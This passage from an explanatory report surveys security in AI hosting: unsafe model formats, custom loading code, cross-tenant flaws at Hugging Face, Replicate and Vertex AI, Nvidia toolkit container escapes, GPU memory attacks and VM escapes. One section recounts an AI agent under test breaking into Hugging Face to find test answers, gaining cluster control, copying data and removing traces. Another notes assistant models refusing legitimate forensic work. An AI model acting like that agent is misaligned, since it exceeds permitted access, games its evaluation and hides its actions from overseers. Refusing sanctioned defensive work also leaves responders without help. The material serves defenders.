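| Pickle, with PyTorch's weights-only setting | Weights | The loader is meant to accept only tables of numbers and simple values |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive, in safe mode | Weights and a text description of the network | Safe mode is meant to prevent it but has had flaws |
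| ONNX | Weights and a graph of operations from a fixed list | The fixed list is meant to prevent it |
| Safetensors | Weights only | No, unless the loading program has a bug |

The safer formats are less convenient. A safetensors file does not describe the network that uses its weights, so the user must get that description elsewhere. The common libraries already include established networks such as ResNet-50, but the description of a new design is often a Python program.

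### Models that need their own code

Researchers who invent a new kind of layer have to give users the code to compute it. The simplest way is to publish Python code alongside the weights, as DeepSeek-R1's repository does. When a user loads the model, the library downloads this code and runs it with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Hugging Face's transformers library does this only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code".

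In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub for models that come with custom loading code, and found about 45,000 repositories. That is a small share of the total, since Hugging Face alone had around 2.1 million models in January 2026. Most of the custom code may be benign.

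Many repositories contain old scripts that nobody uses, so Siddiq and colleagues then traced which files could run during loading. They checked these files with three programs that look for insecure coding habits and a fourth that looks for known signs of malware. An attacker cannot always exploit an insecure habit, such as using an outdated encryption method. They also read about 600 discussions among developers and found persistent confusion about what running remote code involves and widespread reliance on unsafe defaults.

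The simplest way for an attacker to exploit custom code is to copy a popular model, add something harmful to its code and publish the result as an improved version. Taking over a respected developer's account is harder but more effective, because users already trust that developer. If the hospital's server downloads the latest version each time it starts, an attacker who hijacks the account could get new code onto the server at its next restart. Setting the server to use one specific version prevents this, provided that someone checks that version's code first. An attacker who can alter the copy saved on the server can still change what runs, even though the original on the website is clean.

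Checking every model by hand is impractical for the sites. Siddiq and colleagues write that thousands of models arrive on platforms like Hugging Face every day. If 2,000 arrived in a day and each got half an hour of review, a short time for checking somebody else's code, the site would need 125 reviewers working eight-hour days.

### Safe modes and scanners

Keras, another machine learning library, has features intended to make loading a complete model safe. Its current format is an archive containing the weights and a plain-text (JSON) description of the network. Lambda layers can contain arbitrary Python code, but safe mode, which is on by default, blocks the loading of Lambda layers that contain such code.

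To rebuild a network from a text description, the loader finds the components named in the text and sets them up with the values given there. If an attacker can get the loader to set up something dangerous, a text file can be as harmful as a pickle. Digregorio and colleagues examined loading methods advertised as both secure and able to load a complete model, and found six previously unknown flaws, including the first officially recognised ones in Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let a malicious file run any code.

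Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. This is convincing for formats that rebuild a whole model, but much less can go wrong when a loader only copies numbers. They also surveyed practitioners and found that names like "safe mode" increase trust in a setting. Such a name may therefore do harm if it leads someone to open a file they would otherwise have avoided.

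Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for known malware, lists suspicious components in pickle files and uses scanners from the outside companies Protect AI and JFrog. These scans can catch careless attackers and copies of known attacks, but they cannot reliably predict what unfamiliar code will do.

When Wiz tested Hugging Face in 2024, the site marked dangerous pickle files but still let users run them on its servers, because many developers continued to use the format. The warnings could help visitors decide what to download, but they did not stop the servers from opening a marked model when a user requested it.

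### Running a stranger's model

On a platform that runs uploaded models, an attacker can upload a malicious file and run it themselves, without having to persuade staff to open it as they would when attacking a hospital. The code then runs inside the provider's network, perhaps on the same machine as other customers' models.

Wiz did this at Hugging Face with its altered GPT-2. The model ran on a machine rented from Amazon, in a pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together). Amazon's cloud has a metadata service, an internal address where programs can get information about the machine they are running on and temporary credentials issued in that machine's name. The model's pod could request these credentials.

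Wiz used the machine's credentials to obtain a Kubernetes token, which let it list the other pods in the cluster and read stored secrets. It concluded that an attacker could have used these secrets to reach other customers' private models. Wiz called the setting a fairly common mistake and had already used the same technique in a public training exercise. It recommended limiting the number of network hops the metadata service's reply can take. With a limit of one, the reply reaches the machine but normally not the containers on its internal network.

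Wiz found another problem in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. A finished application ran in a fairly restrictive container, but the machine that built it could connect to a registry that held other customers' container images, and Wiz had permission to replace those images. An attacker could have put malicious code in another company's application without accessing that company's account.

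Replicate had avoided some of these mistakes. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the uploaded container had no Kubernetes service account and was not privileged, so it had no special access to the host machine. But it shared a network connection with a trusted program that passed requests between the model and the rest of Replicate. The traffic was unencrypted, and the container had permission to read and create raw network packets.

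Wiz could therefore see the traffic between the trusted program and a queue that held requests from many customers. Wiz did not have the queue's password, but the trusted program had already logged in, so Wiz inserted its own commands into that open connection. Using a second account of its own as the victim, Wiz read a request and its result, and showed that it could change the result. If the hospital had used Replicate, an attacker could have read the dermatologists' requests and changed a high probability of melanoma to a low one.

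*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains that Replicate knew it needed to encrypt its internal traffic but believed that network isolation gave it time to do so. The company had overlooked the shared connection. It removed the raw network permissions within a day of discussing the problem with Wiz, about two weeks after the first report, and encrypted the traffic later in February 2024. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

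Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from publicising such problems, but in these cases the platforms' responses support its claims. Replicate confirmed the flaw and described the repair, and Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problems on its own platform.

### A job with more access than its owner

The flaws at Hugging Face and Replicate could have exposed one customer to another. *ModeLeak*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two flaws in Vertex AI that could have exposed a company's data to its own less trusted users, or to a model one of them had downloaded.

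A Vertex AI customer can write a "custom job", a program that trains or adjusts a model on Google's machines. The job runs under a service account that Google sets up, not the account of the person who started it. By default, the service account could read and change all the storage in the customer's project and read every table in the project's BigQuery databases. Someone whose only permission was to create custom jobs could therefore use all of the service account's permissions.

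Suppose the hospital kept its patients' records in the same project and hired a student to train classifiers, allowing the student to create jobs but not to open the records. The student could still have written a job that read the records and copied them elsewhere, and the hospital's login rules would not have stopped it.

The other flaw concerned models already in use. Unit 42 altered the container image that ran an ordinary model and deployed the model in a test project. The model's service account had read-only access to resources, which was enough to download the images of every other model deployed in the project. It also let Unit 42 copy the project's adapters, small sets of extra weights that contain what a company's own training has added to a language model. Google had disabled the export button for these models, so even the customer could not download them through the website.

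Google has fixed both flaws. Platform designers can easily make the general mistake of giving a service account too many permissions. Broad permissions work for every job and cause no trouble until somebody abuses them, whereas narrow ones make a job fail whenever it needs something the designer did not expect, and users complain immediately. A safer design gives each job its own account, with access only to the data named when the job starts and no more access than the person who starts it.

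### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face and got much further than Wiz had. It was apparently looking for the answers to its test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27.

The intruder got in through a dataset uploaded to Hugging Face, which processes datasets automatically. A dataset's settings can specify where the processing program should find the data. The program checked web addresses against an approved list, which, according to the security software company Elastic, blocked the intruder's early attempts to reach the cloud's metadata service from outside. But the list did not cover files on the processing machine. The intruder uploaded a dataset whose settings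 pointed to local files, and the program returned their contents as if they were ordinary data. The files contained passwords, access tokens and the program's own source code.

So far the intruder had only read files. It then put code in a setting that should have contained a number. The program treated the setting as a template and evaluated the expressions in it, so the intruder could run commands in Hugging Face's cluster. The first disclosure had described both steps as running code, but the later timeline corrected this.

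The intruder's next steps resembled those Wiz had taken two years earlier. The pod could reach Amazon's metadata service, which gave the intruder the machine's identity and a way to request service account tokens. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, adds that a storage driver's service account had overly broad permissions. Kubernetes can use admission policies to reject containers before they start, but none blocked privileged containers. The intruder started a privileged container with access to the host's whole disk and took control of the machine.

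noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day. All times are UTC.

| Date | Actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | First recovered action at 02:28; the intruder sets up a way to send commands and receive results |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Searches for information about possible targets |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Privileged container by 19:53, then control of eleven machines; company's private network at 21:23; administrator of several clusters at 22:43 |
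| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out and removing traces; last action at 14:14, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |

The step at 22:43 needed only one stolen credential, because several clusters used the same connecting service and a setup error had put that service's account in a group with unrestricted rights. The intruder also took credentials for changing Hugging Face's source code and a key for signing identity tokens, which let it create valid tokens.

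Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of this activity, and an AI system linked the signals. But ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the system rated their severity too low and did not alert the on-call staff. The busiest day was a Saturday, when a missed alert is especially harmful.

### What the intruder reached

Hugging Face found that the intruder had opened five customer datasets. An extract on skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* says they contained solutions to two sets of hacking exercises, ExploitGym and CyberGym. The version quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) makes the connection more cautiously, based on the names of the datasets and their files. The intruder also read records of searches made on the dataset server. It read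 an internal database but did not change it, and network records ruled out bulk copying, according to noze.

Investigators found no changes to the public models, datasets or applications. The published software packages and container images matched their expected digital fingerprints. The intruder had proposed a change to the source code, probably to see what the automatic tests would do, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the code itself.

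These findings come from Hugging Face, which brought in outside specialists but has an obvious interest in what the findings show. The comparison of fingerprints is strong evidence if the intruder could not have changed the expected values. Investigators had more difficulty finding everything the intruder read, because it had compressed and disguised the stolen data. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators found the rest after recovering the key used to disguise the data.

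Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because it involved real attack code, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Other companies that expect to use AI after a break-in should test beforehand whether their model will help.

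The damage was small mainly because the intruder had limited aims. It had administrator rights in several clusters and could change source code. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent tried destructive cloud commands only with an option that simulates the result. A criminal with the same access could have deleted data, demanded a ransom or tampered with software that thousands of other companies install.

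Hugging Face made several changes afterwards:

- It closed both routes through the dataset settings.
- It blocked every pod from the metadata service.
- It replaced credentials, including some in clusters that the intruder had not entered, and rebuilt the compromised clusters.
- It gave each cluster separate credentials for the connecting service.
- It tightened the rules for admitting containers.
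- It changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

In 2024, Wiz recommended restricting the metadata service. The 2026 intrusion began in a different part of the platform, so the earlier fix may have worked where Hugging Face applied it. But a company that learns of such a mistake in one service needs to check all its others for it.

### Where the attacks could have stopped

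In each of these attacks, a platform accepted something from an outsider and processed it where the outsider could reach credentials, data or a connection meant for somebody else. For each attack, the table lists one control that would have blocked the route the attacker used.

| Case | What the outsider supplied | What it exposed | Control that would have blocked the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models, 2024 | A pickled model | The machine's identity and the cluster's secrets | Block pods from the metadata service |
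| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Instructions for building a container | Other customers' container images | Limit each build to its own images |
| Replicate, 2024 | A container | Other customers' requests and results | Remove raw network permissions |
| Vertex AI custom jobs | Training code | All storage and tables in the project | Give each job access only to its own data |
| Vertex AI deployed models | An altered container image | Other models in the project | Give each model access only to its own files |
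| Hugging Face, 2026 | A dataset with harmful settings | Several clusters and the source code | Block pods from the metadata service |

The last row is the least certain, because the intruder might have found another way to control the machine if the metadata service had been blocked. It had already read some passwords and tokens from the processing program before it asked for the machine's identity. It tried thousands of actions, most of which failed, and turned to local files when the list of approved addresses stopped it. In that case, an admission rule against privileged containers would have been a second obstacle, and separate credentials would have made it harder to move from one cluster to the next.

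Hugging Face describes the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human could have exploited. The agent was more persistent, because it could test many more routes and keep returning to earlier ones. This makes any single control less reliable than it would be against someone who gives up sooner. It also makes ordinary mistakes more urgent to fix, including those that seem too obscure for anyone to find.

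Legitimate programs may depend on the metadata service, so the operator has to give each one its own identity before blocking the service. A backup program, for example, might use the machine's identity to save files to cloud storage and would otherwise stop working. Rejecting privileged containers causes similar problems for monitoring and storage tools that need access to the host, so administrators have to make exceptions for them and keep the list short.

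A platform can also run each customer's code in a separate virtual machine, which is a stronger boundary than a container. This would not have helped with Vertex AI's excessive permissions, because a service account's credentials still work inside a virtual machine. Separate virtual machines also cost more than containers sharing one kernel, especially when the models need expensive graphics processors. The container software for these processors has also had serious flaws.

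## Separating customers on rented GPUs

Cloud customers shared machines with strangers long before they rented graphics processors (GPUs) to run models. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) tested whether an attacker could get a virtual machine onto the same physical computer as a chosen victim's. They used Amazon's cloud, where customers rented virtual machines and Amazon chose which computers ran them.

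Amazon's internal network addresses followed a pattern that revealed a server's size and location, so the attacker knew what to rent. Amazon also tended to put virtual machines that started at about the same time on the same few computers. The researchers started a victim, waited up to five minutes and then started 20 small virtual machines from another account. In 12 of 30 trials, one of the 20 ran on the same computer as the victim. Each small machine cost 10 cents an hour, so a trial cost about $2. In a longer test, the attack worked about as well two days after the victims had started. To check whether a machine shared the victim's computer, the attacker compared addresses and sent at most two packets, which a victim would hardly notice.

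The researchers had less success stealing information from their neighbours. By timing the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that neighbours share, they could tell when another customer's machine was busy and estimate its web traffic. They did not extract encryption keys, and they expected that to be harder on a busy cloud machine.

Ristenpart and colleagues suggested letting customers pay for computers that would hold only their own virtual machines. A customer would pay for some unused space, but never more than one computer's worth. The researchers estimated that a computer held eight small virtual machines, so a customer using only that size would waste at most about 80 cents an hour.

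### Why GPUs reopened the question

Exclusive use of a computer costs much more when it is full of GPUs. Suppose the hospital rents GPUs at $3 an hour each to run its melanoma classifier and a small language model, and the provider uses eight-GPU servers. One GPU costs $26,280 a year and a whole server $210,240. The classifier would leave even one GPU idle most of the time, so both the hospital and the provider have a reason to share.

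GPU servers are also harder to share safely. The driver runs partly inside the operating system kernel, with full privileges, and takes commands from every program that uses the GPU. The driver and the chip also have to keep programs apart in the GPU's own memory. Servers that train large models together need fast networks, such as InfiniBand, which let one server read and write another's memory directly. This is convenient within one organisation but dangerous when different customers rent the servers.

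Much of this equipment belongs to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### How a container gets a GPU

A GPU driver has one part in the host's kernel and another in libraries that ordinary programs call, and the two have to match. Developers who build a container image do not know which driver version the host will have. Nvidia's Container Toolkit solves this by adding the host's libraries to the container as it starts. Wiz describes the sequence:

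1. A user asks Docker to start a container with access to a GPU.
2. The toolkit adds a hook, an instruction to run a helper program, to the container's start-up settings.
3. A program called runc gives the container its own view of files and processes.
4. The helper runs on the host and attaches the GPU and the driver's libraries to the container.
5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the customer's program.

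The helper has to run outside the container because a container that could attach the host's devices and files to itself would not be isolated. The helper therefore has the host's privileges, but it works on files from the customer's image before some of the container's restrictions are in place. A customer who can trick the helper can get around the container's isolation.

### Escapes through Nvidia's toolkit

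Wiz reported a way to do this on September 1, 2024, and Nvidia released a fix on September 26, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a race condition. The helper checked a list of file locations and then attached them one at a time, so a malicious image could change what a location referred to after the check and make the helper attach the host's whole disk to the container.

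The container could only read the disk, but the disk contained Docker's control socket, which accepts commands even when the files around it are read-only. Attackers could use the socket to start a privileged container and take over the host.

Nvidia's own security team and the security company Trend Micro both found that Nvidia's first fix was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that versions up to 1.17.3 remained vulnerable in their default settings, so an operator who had updated promptly in September still needed another update the following year.

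The next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. One of the toolkit's helpers accepted environment variables from the customer's image, and an environment variable can tell a program to load extra code. A customer could therefore make the helper run their code with the host's privileges. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the attack needed only three lines of build instructions and a malicious library. Wiz's researchers demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025 and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Nvidia announced the fix on July 15, and Wiz published the method two days later.

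| Flaw | What went wrong | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | File locations could change after the check | 1.16.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Attackers could get round the first fix | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | The helper accepted settings from the customer's image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another race between a check and its use | 1.19.1 |

The last row comes from Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as published on July 1, 2026 and rates its severity 8.5 out of 10. In May 2026, two of the three teams that attacked the toolkit at the next Pwn2Own in Berlin succeeded, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Providers should therefore expect more flaws of this kind.

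Changing how containers connected to the GPU did not reliably protect systems from these flaws. The 2024 flaw did not affect systems that used the Container Device Interface, a newer standard for giving containers access to hardware. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the 2025 flaw affected only systems that used this interface, so an operator who had switched to it to avoid the first flaw could have been exposed to the second.

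Wiz estimates that the 2025 flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). That figure includes environments where a stranger could not use the flaw to attack another customer. A company that runs only its own images on its own machines faces much less risk than a provider that accepts images from anyone, though an employee could still download a malicious image.

### What an escape exposed at two providers

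Wiz tried the 2024 flaw on commercial AI clouds, including Replicate, where it had earlier reached a shared queue of customers' requests through a network connection. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe how they this time escaped from their container to the host, where they found the password to such a queue. An attacker could have used it to read or interfere with other customers' prompts and results.

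At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, the host's disk contained credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. With these, Ben-Sasson and Riancho could list more than 700 machines and read stored secrets, including a key to a registry of container images. They concluded that an attacker could have reached customers' models and source code. In both cases, the escape gave them access to one machine, and credentials stored there gave them access to much more. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 spread in a similar way.

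Wiz advises never relying on containers alone to separate customers, and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor, Google's software that puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host. But the 2024 flaw affected gVisor too, because the toolkit's helper attached the host's files from outside the sandbox. On some versions of Linux, the last step of the attack had to be changed to work with gVisor. gVisor can still block many attacks on the kernel, but an operator should not count on it to contain a mistake in the GPU helper.

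### Tests at 25 GPU providers

Nanos and colleagues tested 25 providers and 32 clusters in depth, mostly between April and July 2026. They used machines supplied by the providers, as a customer would, and looked for flaws that others had already made public, some more than three years earlier.

In the most serious case, the provider used vCluster, software that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. Customers had their own control software, but their containers ran on the same machines. The testers could see the names other customers gave parts of their systems. The rest of the software was more than two years out of date. The rules that should have blocked traffic between customers did not work properly, and the program that manages containers on each machine had a public internet address.

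None of these mistakes was necessarily disastrous alone, but together they gave an attacker three possible ways to run code as another customer. The testers built one of them in an afternoon and demonstrated it between two of their own accounts. The provider took a few months to fix the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

One of the real customers on that cluster sold access to language models. The cluster provider's mistake could have let an attacker read the prompts of that company's users and change the answers, though those users might never have heard of the provider. If a programmer had connected one of those models to a coding agent that runs commands without asking, an altered answer could have made the agent install malware on the programmer's computer.

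Another provider gave each customer a dashboard with measurements from their own machines. The testers' dashboard initially showed a stranger's machine as well. After reporting this, they found that the dashboard used a key that could read every customer's logs and measurements, and that it hid other customers' data only in the display. The customers included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The exposed data included project names, GPU use and the number of requests to language models. Nanos and colleagues do not report finding weights or prompts in it, but an attacker could have used it to choose a target.

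Several providers had also not patched CVE-2025-23266, which Nvidia fixed in July 2025, so the testers could use it to escape from containers. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so the escape gave them control of the virtual machine but not the physical host. They did not try to go further. Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates highly, was running an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum in two environments. Only a handful of providers tracked security announcements automatically, and most of the others patched monthly or less often.

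These findings deserve some caution. SemiAnalysis sells research and rates GPU providers, so a dramatic article about their security also advertises its ratings. The article does not name the providers in the worst cases, which protects their customers but means outsiders cannot check the details. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors, which is pressure that an ordinary security researcher could rarely apply. Most of the evidence is individual cases, which show that commercial providers make these mistakes but not how often, so the title's claim that "most" neoclouds are bad at security is harder to support than the cases themselves.

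vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms the main case and attributes it to the provider's configuration, which used "shared nodes" suited to teams inside one company. vCluster's documentation tells operators who need strong separation to use "private nodes", which give each customer their own machines.

This is a reasonable defence, but private nodes became generally available only in August 2025. The provider was running an old version and may not have had that option when it built the service. vCluster also has a commercial interest in the advice, since it sells products for automating private nodes, though it acknowledges that private nodes also need a correctly separated network.

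### Networks and network cards

InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys. The network's management software gives each server one or more keys, and two servers can communicate only if they share a suitable key. A default partition can contain every server, so a provider that creates a partition for a customer must also remove the customer's servers from the default one.

One provider in the SemiAnalysis tests had not finished this job. The testers queried the network and received 532 server names and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. They stopped there and told the provider to remove the default partition. This test seems to date from November 2025, before the main round. The provider's marketing department later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or soften its description of the visible endpoints, and said the provider's engineers had fixed the keys by the end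 of 2025.

At another provider, the testers' four servers belonged to both a private partition and the default one. The testers could see 80 machines on the network, but a basic test of the connection between their own four failed. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its setup. A customer would probably have reported the failed connection because it would have stopped their work, but would have had no reason to notice the 80 visible machines.

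Network cards create a less obvious problem. Nvidia's BlueField card has its own processor, memory and Linux system, which providers use to enforce the rules that keep customers' traffic apart. By default, the card trusts the administrator of the server it is plugged into.

That makes sense in a company's own data centre. But a customer who rents a whole GPU server usually gets administrator rights on it, and is the person the card is supposed to restrict. The customer may be able to reach the card's processor through a management link and even install new software on it. SemiAnalysis checked only a few providers for this link and found it open on at least one machine.

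A customer's changes to the network card can also outlast the rental. Providers normally erase a server's disk before renting it to someone else, but the card's software isn't stored on that disk, so the next customer could receive a compromised card. Nvidia offers a "zero-trust" setting that closes the link, and Nanos and colleagues recommend also reinstalling the card's software between customers.

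### Reading and changing GPU memory

Customers who share a GPU face further risks. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs. An attacker who could run a GPU program on the same machine could read what another program had left there.

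On one AMD card, a language model with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 megabytes per query, enough for an attacker to reconstruct its answer. The leaked data included the input to the model's projection layer, which computes scores for the next token. Because the model was public, the attacker already had that layer's weights and could finish the calculation. With a private model, the attacker would have needed another way to get those weights. The researchers did not find the flaw in the Nvidia GPUs they tested, which limits its importance for most AI clouds.

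An attacker may also be able to change another customer's weights. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto produced eight such flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000 in an attack they called GPUHammer.

One flip can ruin a model because of the way computers store fractions. A common format uses 16 bits: a sign $s$, a five-bit exponent $e$ and a ten-bit fraction $m$. For ordinary values, the number is

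$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

Changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent. The weight becomes $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as large, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That value then affects every later calculation. In the Toronto experiments, a single flip reduced image classifiers' accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The networks included ResNet-50, on which the hospital's classifier is based.

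The attack worked only if the attacker's program ran on the same GPU as the victim's, the victim's weights were stored in one of the few places where a bit would flip, and error correction was off, as it was by default on that card. Error correction repairs single flips, but turning it on slowed some models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The researchers saw no flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU. A hospital that tests its classifier regularly would also soon notice such a large drop in accuracy.

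In 2026, other teams used Rowhammer to take control of a whole computer by flipping bits in the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was turned off. GPUBreach, by Saileshwar and colleagues, worked with it turned on by also exploiting flaws in Nvidia's driver. These experiments used cards with GDDR6 memory, and many data-centre GPUs use a different kind.

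Huq, Lin and colleagues, in *Navigating the Threat Landscape for Cloud-Based GPUs*, rate snooping between virtual machines that share a GPU as a high risk, mainly because its consequences would be severe. They rate its likelihood as medium, below that of denial-of-service attacks and cryptocurrency mining. That ranking fits the experiments, since an attacker who finds an unpatched toolkit or a monitoring key with excessive permissions doesn't need to find a vulnerable memory cell.

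### Comparing the ways to separate customers

GPU providers can divide their machines among customers in several ways. The simplest is to let customers' programs take turns on one GPU, which uses the hardware efficiently, but the programs then share its memory. Some Nvidia data-centre GPUs can also be split into up to seven hardware partitions, each with its own share of memory and processing power. Providers can also give each customer a separate virtual machine, which the table assumes has at least one whole GPU.

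| Arrangement | What customers still share | Effect of a container escape through the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Containers taking turns on a GPU | GPU, driver, kernel and network | Reaches other customers |
| Containers with hardware partitions of a GPU | Driver, kernel, network and parts of the GPU | Reaches other customers |
| Containers inside a separate virtual machine for each customer | Hypervisor, host kernel and network | Stops at the customer's own virtual machine |
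| A whole machine for each customer | Network, and over time the hardware itself | Stops at the customer's own machine |

Hardware partitions should make it much harder to read or disturb a neighbour's GPU memory, and they stop one customer from using all the processing power. But they do not protect the host's operating system. If two customers' containers use different partitions but share a kernel, one customer can still use the flaws in Nvidia's toolkit to take over the host and the other's container. Partitions offer better protection when the provider also gives each customer a virtual machine.

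A separate virtual machine with its own GPU would suit the hospital at $26,280 a year. The GPU driver and Nvidia's toolkit can run inside it, so a flaw in either would expose only the hospital's files. The hospital would still have to keep both up to date, because a malicious model downloaded by its staff could use such a flaw to escape its container.

Renting a whole machine keeps other customers off the hardware, as Ristenpart and colleagues proposed in 2009, but security then depends more on the network and the network card. The provider must also clean each machine thoroughly between customers. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI companies rent whole machines, trust nothing by default and usually give the provider only read access to their systems. A company whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce can justify the expense more easily than a hospital with a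 100-megabyte classifier.

None of these arrangements protects customers from a provider that can control the host. Encrypted GPU computing tries to address that problem.

### PwnEscape and the limits of virtual machines

In October 2026, a flaw called PwnEscape showed how a virtual machine could fail to contain the code inside it. Vercel, which hosts web applications, had offered up to $1 million in prizes for breaking out of its sandboxes. Each sandbox ran a customer's code in a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

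Yibelo's *PwnEscape* recounts how researchers at the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw within three days. They attacked the host's Linux kernel, which handles the network packets that leave a virtual machine. A specially made packet could pass the kernel's checks and then confuse the code that handled it. Because the flaw was in the kernel, a perfect hypervisor would not have prevented the attack.

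How much the researchers demonstrated depended on whose machines they used. On Vercel's live service, they could make each packet carry back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). That is enough for a typical encryption key, if the key is in the right place. Collecting 100 megabytes, the size of the hospital's model, would take more than 3 million packets. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets.

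The researchers set up their own machines to match Vercel's and crashed the host with two packets, which would have stopped every sandbox on it. They also gained full control of a host. Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* later described taking over the host of a Firecracker system from inside a microVM. Nobody had reported a real attack when the flaw became public. The fix adds a check in five places in the kernel's networking code, and its author called it only a partial defence.

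PwnEscape was the latest of several such flaws that year. In June, *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) described an escape from virtual machines on Arm processors, apparently the first publicly known for Linux's hypervisor on that hardware. In August, Kim disclosed Zapscape, which affects hosts that let customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines (The Hacker News, 2026). A provider can avoid Zapscape by turning that feature off for customers it does not trust. PwnEscape was harder to avoid because nearly every virtual machine needs a network.

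### What a second boundary still buys

A second boundary remains useful because an attacker has to get through both at once. Suppose that flaws in the container software leave a provider exposed on 30 days a year, and unrelated flaws in its virtual machines leave it exposed on 10. If the dates are independent, the expected number of days on which both are open is

$$365 \times \frac{30}{365} \times \frac{10}{365} \approx 0.8$$

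This benefit depends on patching. A provider whose software is two years out of date may have open flaws in both boundaries every day, so the second boundary only makes the attack more work. The numbers also overstate the benefit if one mistake opens both boundaries, such as storing a credential for the whole cluster inside each virtual machine.

One boundary can also protect another. Zapscape requires control of the kernel inside the virtual machine, so a malicious model in one of the hospital's containers would first have to escape that container, and an updated toolkit might stop it there. A malicious customer who rents a virtual machine directly already has that control. Providers that rent to anyone therefore have to patch the host first.

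The hospital can check some of this itself. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares the software on a rented machine with a list of versions that have known flaws. The program can check only what a customer can see, so the hospital should also ask the provider whether customers ever share a machine, who can read its logs, and whether the provider reinstalls the network card's software between rentals. The hospital can also run a test from vCluster without the provider's cooperation, by trying to contact machines outside its own network and seeing whether any answer.

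## Leaks between users of a shared language model

A separate virtual machine isolates the hospital's classifier from other customers' programs, but it doesn't protect the hospital's chatbot, which uses a large language model that the provider runs for many customers at once. The same running program processes all their requests, so no kernel or hypervisor separates one customer's requests from another's.

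### Batching and the key-value cache

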